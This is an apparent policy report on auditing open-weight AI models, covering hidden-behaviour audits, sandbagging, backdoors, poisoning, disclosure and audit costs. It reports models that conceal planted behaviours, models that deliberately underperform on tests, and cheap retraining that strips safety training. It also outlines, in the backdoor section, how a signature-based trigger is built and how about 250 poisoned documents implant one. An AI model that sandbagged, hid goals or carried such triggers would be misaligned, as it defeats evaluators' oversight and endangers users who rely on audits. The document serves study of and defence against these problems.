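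*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test, with 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country. The models don't reveal these behaviours when asked directly. An AI agent investigated the models with different sets of tools. Tools for examining a model's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only sent prompts, especially when a second model generated a wide variety of prompts. Some tools that had worked well on their own didn't help the agent, because it also had to choose when to use them and interpret their output.

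This is encouraging for auditors without training data, since anyone can send prompts to a downloaded model. But the success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. It was easier to find in models that had learned it from documents than in models that had learned it from examples, and extra training in concealment made it harder still to find.

AISI set its auditors a different problem in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). Sandbagging means performing worse on a test than one could. One team prepared five models, some of which hid part of their ability, and another team tried to identify those models but couldn't do so reliably. Some of the models imitated a weaker model so well that the auditors couldn't detect the sandbagging from their answers. Briefly training a suspect model on a correct example did restore its full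 ability, but the same training sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging, which made them look as if they had been.

That result is a problem for government evaluations, which rely on a model's score reflecting its ability. There is no evidence that any model CAISI tested was sandbagging. An evaluator with the weights can at least retrain the model and test it again, which customers of a closed model usually can't do.

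In all these experiments, the auditors knew or strongly suspected that there was something to find. Someone who examines a real model doesn't know whether there is, and has to decide when to stop looking. Researchers could measure how often auditors raise false alarms by including more untouched models, as AISI did. This matters because a method that finds a secret in every model is useless.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

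Better tools might raise these success rates, but there is a mathematical limit. Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a dishonest trainer can hide some backdoors from every efficient test. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, which in practice excludes tests that would take longer than the age of the universe.

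In the paper's example, a bank hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company returns a model that works well on every application the bank tries. But the company can tell a customer how to make tiny changes to an application, perhaps in the last digits of a few numbers, so that the model approves it.

Their most general construction uses digital signatures, which let anyone check that a message came from the holder of a secret key but let nobody else produce a valid signature. In outline:

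1. The trainer makes a secret signing key and a public checking key.
2. The trainer adds the checking procedure to the model.
3. For an ordinary input, the check fails and the model gives its normal answer.
4. If tiny details of the input form a valid signature, the model gives the answer the trainer wants.

A tester who found an input that triggered the backdoor would have forged a signature. If forging signatures is infeasible, as the security of much of the internet assumes, then finding a trigger by sending inputs is infeasible too. In formal terms, take any efficient tester D that can question a model but not look inside. If h is the honest model and h′ the one with the backdoor, then

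| Pr[D accepts h] − Pr[D accepts h′] |

is negligible, which means that it shrinks faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of the key's length. D does no better than guessing.

This holds for any type of model, but only while the tester can't see the weights, which might reveal the checking procedure. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore proved a stronger result for a simple type of model whose training begins with a set of random numbers. A dishonest trainer draws these numbers from a distribution with a secret pattern. Even a tester who has the complete model and its training data can't tell them from ones drawn honestly, if a certain cryptographic problem is as hard as researchers believe.

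Nobody has proved the stronger theorem for large language models, which have a different design, though it would be alarming for open-weight models if it applied to them. The theorem also concerns what a skilled and dishonest trainer could do. A real attacker might well be clumsy, and the theorem doesn't make clumsy backdoors any harder to find.

It also doesn't rule out removing a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), by Goldwasser and three co-authors, describes ways to do this for certain simple kinds of problem. Checking how the developer trained the model could also help. The stronger construction tampers only with the random numbers used in training, so an auditor could defeat it by making sure those numbers came from an honest source. For AI models, then, auditing the training as it happens may achieve more than studying the finished weights ever more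 closely.

### Poisoned data

A backdoor can also get into a model without its developer's knowledge. Developers train language models on text from the internet, where anyone can publish. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights) and added harmful documents to their training data. About 250 documents were enough to make each model produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared in its prompt, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

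Before this experiment, many researchers had assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. For the largest model tested, the 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the training text. An auditor with the full data would have to find one harmful piece of text for every half a million or more harmless ones of the same size.

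The experiment used a nearly harmless backdoor, and it is uncertain how far the result extends to more complicated behaviours or to the largest current models. Developers also train models further after this stage, which may weaken a backdoor. But the finding gives users a reason not to rely on trust in the developer alone, because an honest company could release a poisoned model and vouch for it without knowing it was poisoned.

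Having the weights helps defenders somewhat. Microsoft researchers described a scanner for open-weight models in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026). It relies on models' tendency to memorise poisoned examples. The scanner gets a model to repeat fragments of what it learned, then checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour as a trigger would. It works best if the trigger always produces much the same output. Like an antivirus program, it can find the kinds of backdoor its designers anticipated, but a clean result doesn't prove that a model is safe.

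### A fix that can't reach every copy

An auditor might find something dangerous in a model's weights. When ordinary software has a flaw, many users never install the patch, as the unpatched PHP servers showed. But those users have a reason to update, because they are mostly putting themselves and their own visitors at risk.

Whether people replace flawed weights depends on who the flaw harms. If a model is easy to hijack, its users are the victims and will want the improved version. But if a model gives useful help with cyberattacks, the people who most need to replace it are the ones who want that help, and they can keep the old copy. A company with a closed model can change it on its own servers for every customer on the same day. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a new version and take down the old one but, as AISI notes, can't recall copies that people already have. AISI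 has called the result "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", in a warning quoted by The Decoder.

Users can also undo a fix by retraining. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade, Lermen and colleagues spent less than $200 to remove the safety training from one of Meta's open models, which kept its general abilities. Because open models are so easy to modify, people make thousands of variants, adapting a model to their language or shrinking it to fit a laptop. If the original has a backdoor, some variants will probably inherit it. The maker of each affected variant would have to start again from a corrected version, much as every program that had bundled Starlette needed a rebuild.

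Retraining also helps honest users. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek R1 that it had retrained to answer questions censored in China. It didn't need DeepSeek's permission or cooperation, whereas an auditor who finds a flaw in a closed model has to wait for the company to act. An open model with an absent developer is in a better position than TrueCrypt was, because its licence usually makes clear that others may repair it.

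Coordinated disclosure also works differently for open models. Secrecy about a software flaw can end once a patch is ready, but no patch will reach the people who misuse a dangerous ability in published weights, so there is no natural date for ending secrecy. An early warning still helps defenders strengthen the systems that the model might attack.

Weights are best examined before release, because so little can be done afterwards. A developer who learns then that a model is dangerous can retrain it, delay it or keep it closed. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to make a safeguard last by removing text related to biological weapons from the training data, so that the model never learned it. The models then withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on such text, far more than most safeguards added at the end of training can withstand. However, they could still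 use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

CAISI says it finished assessing GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, 22 days after Z.ai released the weights. That is quick by the standards of software audits, and the assessment gave companies useful advice on whether to adopt the model, but by then anyone could already have downloaded the weights.

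## Who could audit open AI models regularly

The most detailed plan for regular AI audits covers only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps secret, but parts of it also suit open ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts check the safety and security claims of companies whose models are no more than a year behind the best. The auditors would see non-public information such as internal test results and records of decisions.

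### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose auditing whole companies, because a report on one product can be accurate and still mislead. A company might offer a well-guarded public chatbot while its own staff use a more capable model with few safeguards. An auditor who examined only the chatbot would miss the greater danger. A small change after the audit, such as letting the chatbot use a new tool, could also make the report outdated.

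The plan has four levels of audit. Brundage and colleagues call their cost estimates highly uncertain.

| Level | Length | Estimated cost | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Any deliberate concealment |
| 2 | Several months | $1 million or more | Secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| 3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Tampering with the auditors' monitoring tools |
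| 4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Tricks that nobody has thought of yet |

At level 1, auditors send prompts to the model through the company's servers, read some internal documents and mostly rely on the company's statements for the rest. At level 2, they also repeat some of the company's own tests and interview staff to learn whether people follow the written policies. At level 3, they get the weights, the training data and the right to examine any decision. Level 4 adds unannounced inspections and checks on the computer chips, and might be strict enough to verify an agreement between the United States and China. The paper recommends level 1 for all frontier companies and level 2 soon for the leading ones. In January 2026 it judged level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible.

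Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets the weights, which an auditor of a closed model would see in full only at level 3, but not the staff interviews or written company statements that an auditor would get even at level 1. An outsider can therefore study the model closely while knowing very little about how the company made it.

Auditors would examine slow-changing things, such as a company's safety culture, once or twice a year. A new model or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and software would monitor for changes between reviews. A certificate would lapse as soon as the conditions it was based on changed.

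### Keeping auditors independent

Under the plan, an auditor's pay can't depend on the result, and a lead auditor can't own shares in the audited company. Brundage and colleagues don't think that is enough, because an auditor who hopes for another contract still has a reason to be lenient. At level 3, they would require the money to come from someone other than the company. Insurers could pay, or a regulator could collect a levy from the whole industry. They don't choose between these options, but they wanted progress on them by the end of 2026.

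Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, also founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes such audits but doesn't plan to conduct any. At its launch, AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of work, according to *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026). Some donors were non-executive employees of AI companies. AVERI accepts credits from AI developers for using their models, but no cash, according to *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (TBPN Digest, 2026).

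Two nonprofits that test models accept some money linked to AI companies but limit it. FAR.AI caps income from commercial AI developers at 10% of its revenue, according to FAR.AI's *We are committed to transparency*. METR accepts donations from AI companies' employees, except senior decision-makers, and keeps these donations below half its funding, according to its leader, Elizabeth Barnes.

Such rules can't remove every pressure on evaluators. Evaluators of closed models need the developer's permission to access the next one, which gives them another reason to soften criticism. Evaluators of open-weight models don't have this problem because they can download the next model without permission.

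### What changes when the weights are public

In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version, but it couldn't have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses this contrast to explain why open models need methods of their own, and lists 16 unsolved technical problems.

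Two of their topics bear directly on audits. One is testing after tampering, in which evaluators retrain a model to remove its safeguards or strengthen a dangerous ability, since some users will do the same. The other is staged release, in which the developer gives a limited group access before publishing the weights. Auditors could then report problems while the developer can still change every copy.

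OpenAI's release of gpt-oss is a partial precedent. The company let outside experts criticise drafts of its assessment of how dangerous the model could become after retraining. The experts could recommend changes to the assessment and the safeguards, but they didn't examine the whole company.

### The auditors due by 31 December

On 29 September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection that each company should have: internal controls on its models, a team that checks those controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives their reports.

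In December the companies agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The board committees also aim to meet by 31 January, but even a level 1 audit typically takes several weeks, so some may meet before an outside auditor has anything to report.

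The accord creates no legal duty, though its text acknowledges that laws may follow. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies "have to self-police" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Stan's *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (2026) reports that Microsoft and Amazon attended but didn't sign.

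Some signatories, including OpenAI and Meta, publish open-weight models, so the accord could cover the most capable of these. But under the accord, companies are supposed to monitor their models after release, and a developer can't monitor a copy that runs on somebody else's computer. An auditor could check how the company decided to publish the weights, but would have few post-release controls to examine.

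No Chinese company signed, and Trump has rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (*The Star*, 2026). Europe's voluntary code of practice asks AI developers to let outsiders evaluate their models, but as of January 2026 neither Meta nor the Chinese companies had signed it. Brundage and colleagues knew of no Chinese model that outsiders had tested before release. Chinese data laws and American export controls would make it hard for a foreign auditor to examine a company such as Moonshot or Z.ai, but they don't prevent anyone from testing weights the company has already published.

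### Which software lessons carry over

An intermediary between payer and auditor, such as OSTIF, would work for open models with little change. It could hire AI evaluators to test the weights and an ordinary audit firm to review the serving software, and it wouldn't need the developer's consent for either. But nationality would matter more than it does for software. An American organisation that mostly criticised Chinese models would look partisan even if its criticisms were right. To address this, the intermediary could give each model to two teams from different countries and publish their disagreements.

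Pooled money suits open models, as it suits libraries, because an audit of a public file helps everyone who uses it. Alpha-Omega's funders mainly support software they depend on, but several of the richest AI companies sell closed models that compete with open ones, and they would gain if an audit made an open one look dangerous. A fund could adopt FAR.AI's 10% limit and raise the rest from governments, insurers and companies that only use the models.

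An open model can do harm by failing or by working well for a criminal, so the fund would need two measures of criticality. It would have to choose some models for how many people rely on them and others for what they can do. Download counts are only a rough guide to reliance, as they are for software, because a cloud company may download a model once and serve it to a million people. The fund would also have to choose quickly, because a model can be superseded within months. CAISI assessed Kimi K3 in July 2026, and the weights of its successor were public by November.

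Auditors of open AI models can publish their reports, as auditors of open-source software do, but they should keep some test questions private and have a second team check those questions. If auditors publish all of them, developers can train the next model on them, and it will score better without being safer. Auditors should also publish a hash of the exact file they tested. Many altered copies of a model may circulate under similar names, and the hash would let users check that their copy is the one in the report.

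Paying for fixes makes little sense when the developer is a large company that can afford them. The money would do more good if it went to volunteers who maintain the software that serves models, or to people who make variants of the models. It could also pay an independent team to retrain a model whose developer refuses to act. Perplexity retrained DeepSeek R1 at its own expense. But paying for fixes won't remove a dangerous ability that users want to keep.

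Repeat audits work differently for open models than for software, because a published file of weights never changes. Everything around the file does change, including the serving software, the tools people connect to the model and the methods for attacking it. A new version of the weights should trigger a new audit, and so should a much better way of testing old weights. If a later team finds a danger that an earlier team missed in the same file, the difference must come from the testing, whereas with software the code may have changed too. Nobody could repeat audits for the thousands of variants people make, so auditors would have to sample the popular ones.

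### Disclosure without a central patch

Software researchers usually know where to report a flaw and can often do so without fear of a lawsuit. In *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues ask AI companies to offer similar legal protection, as well as technical protection, to people who test their models in good faith. They focus on closed models with millions of users. Testing such a model can break the company's terms of use, and the company could close the tester's account in response. Someone testing a downloaded copy of an open model doesn't need an account, so the harder question is what to do with the findings.

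Suppose a million people use a program with a serious flaw, and attackers have a 5% chance of discovering it at the start of each month. The developer needs three months to make a fix, and 80% of users install it immediately. Now suppose an open-weight model contains a hidden trigger that attackers could use against a million users. Everything else is the same, except only 30% of users switch to the corrected version, because many run old copies or unmaintained variants. A user is exposed in any month when attackers know about the flaw and the user doesn't have the fix. Publishing the flaw reveals it to attackers. The table shows the expected exposure over a year, in millions of user-months.

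| What the finder does | Software | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes at once | 4.8 | 9.3 |
| Tells the developer and publishes with the fix after three months | 2.1 | 6.6 |
| Tells nobody | 3.3 | 3.3 |

In both cases, waiting for the fix before publishing is better than publishing at once. For the software, waiting is also better than never publishing, which is why coordinated disclosure works. For the model, staying silent exposes fewer people than publishing with the fix, because publication informs every attacker while the fix reaches only 30% of users. On these numbers, silence remains the better choice for more than four years.

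The result depends mainly on how many users switch to the new version. Publication becomes the better choice within the first year if about 67% do. The finder should therefore try to raise that share before publishing by privately warning the sites that host the model, the cloud companies that run it and the makers of popular variants. If a few cloud companies serve most of the users, they could replace the model on the same day, and ordinary coordinated disclosure would work again. Better methods for tracing variants, another of the problems on Casper and colleagues' list, would help for the same reason, as would staged release.

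The example assumes that users want the fix, but people who misuse a dangerous ability don't want it removed. When an audit finds such an ability, the auditor could publish that it exists and how serious it is, but share the method only with people who need it to strengthen their defences. The auditor should also review at fixed intervals, perhaps every six months, whether to keep the method secret.

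### A yearly round for ten models

No price list exists for regular audits of open models, but the existing figures allow a rough estimate. It rests on seven assumptions:

1. The round covers ten widely downloaded models, which between them use three serving programs.
2. Examining one set of weights costs as much as a level 1 audit. The team saves time on negotiating access but spends it on retraining the model to see how dangerous it can become.
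3. The auditors rent their own computers, because no developer provides them. Each model needs 32 high-end chips for six weeks at $3 an hour per chip, or about $97,000.
4. An audit of each serving program costs $67,000, the average for OSTIF's audits in 2024.
5. Each developer publishes one major new version during the year. Examining it costs a third as much as the first examination, including computing.
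6. The fund sets aside $50,000 per model for fixes to serving software and variants.
7. Management takes 25% of all spending, as it did at OSTIF in 2025. This pays for choosing the models, hiring the auditors and passing on their findings.

The low and high columns use the bottom and top of the price range for level 1, and the middle column uses $450,000. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

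| Item | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examining the weights | 3.00 | 4.50 | 6.00 |
| Computing | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Serving software | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| New versions | 1.00 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| Fixes | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Management | 1.89 | 2.56 | 3.22 |
| **Total** | **7.56** | **10.23** | **12.89** |

The middle estimate is about $1 million per model, nearly four times what OSTIF spent on all its work in 2025. If people downloaded each model as often as they download gpt-oss-120b, the audit would cost about three cents per download. Auditing the serving software accounts for only 2% of the total and uses methods auditors already know well, so a fund with little money should start there.

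The work wouldn't require many people. At the average hourly price of OSTIF's seven 2024 audits, $450,000 buys about 1,780 hours, almost as many as those audits took in total. Ten models and their new versions would occupy about 13 full-time auditors. That is a small share even of the few hundred people worldwide who, Brundage and colleagues estimate, work full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI.

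Money would be harder to find. If contributions from AI developers were limited to 10%, they could give about $1 million, and others would have to provide the remaining $9.2 million. The British AISI, which already employs more than 100 technical staff, could pay for the whole round with about an eighth of its £66 million annual funding, at $1.30 to the pound. But if one government paid for everything, it would probably choose the models that worried it most. It would be better for several governments to share the cost and for an independent manager to choose the models and teams.

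### What such an audit could promise

A sceptic could object that this round would spend $10 million on ten reports that offer more assurance than audits can support. Auditors have struggled to find hidden behaviour that researchers planted on purpose, and cryptographers have proved that no efficient test can detect certain backdoors. A level 1 audit can't rule out deliberate concealment even when the company cooperates, and many developers of open models might not cooperate at all. Users may also run a model quite different from the one in the report, because with enough retraining, as Casper and colleagues put it, "safeguards for any model can be undone". A hospital might still see the word "audited" and not check any further.

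Supporters can reply that software audits can't prove the absence of flaws either but are still worth paying for. Auditors of an open model could make narrower claims, which doubtful readers could check by repeating the tests, since the weights are public. For example, they might report that they retrained a particular weights file for six weeks and it still couldn't complete a specific simulated cyberattack, or that hidden instructions in emails hijacked it in 12% of trials. The retraining also partly answers the point about altered copies, since it shows some of what a determined user could do to the model, although a more skilled user might get further.

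The sceptics are right about backdoors and secret loyalties, and no audit of finished weights should pass a model on those. The case for audits is stronger for hijacking, measurable abilities and serving software, where testers can find real problems and users can act on the results. A hospital that wants an AI agent to sort its email would learn something useful from an audit report. A defence ministry that fears a deliberate backdoor would learn much less, and would need auditors who could watch the developer train the model.
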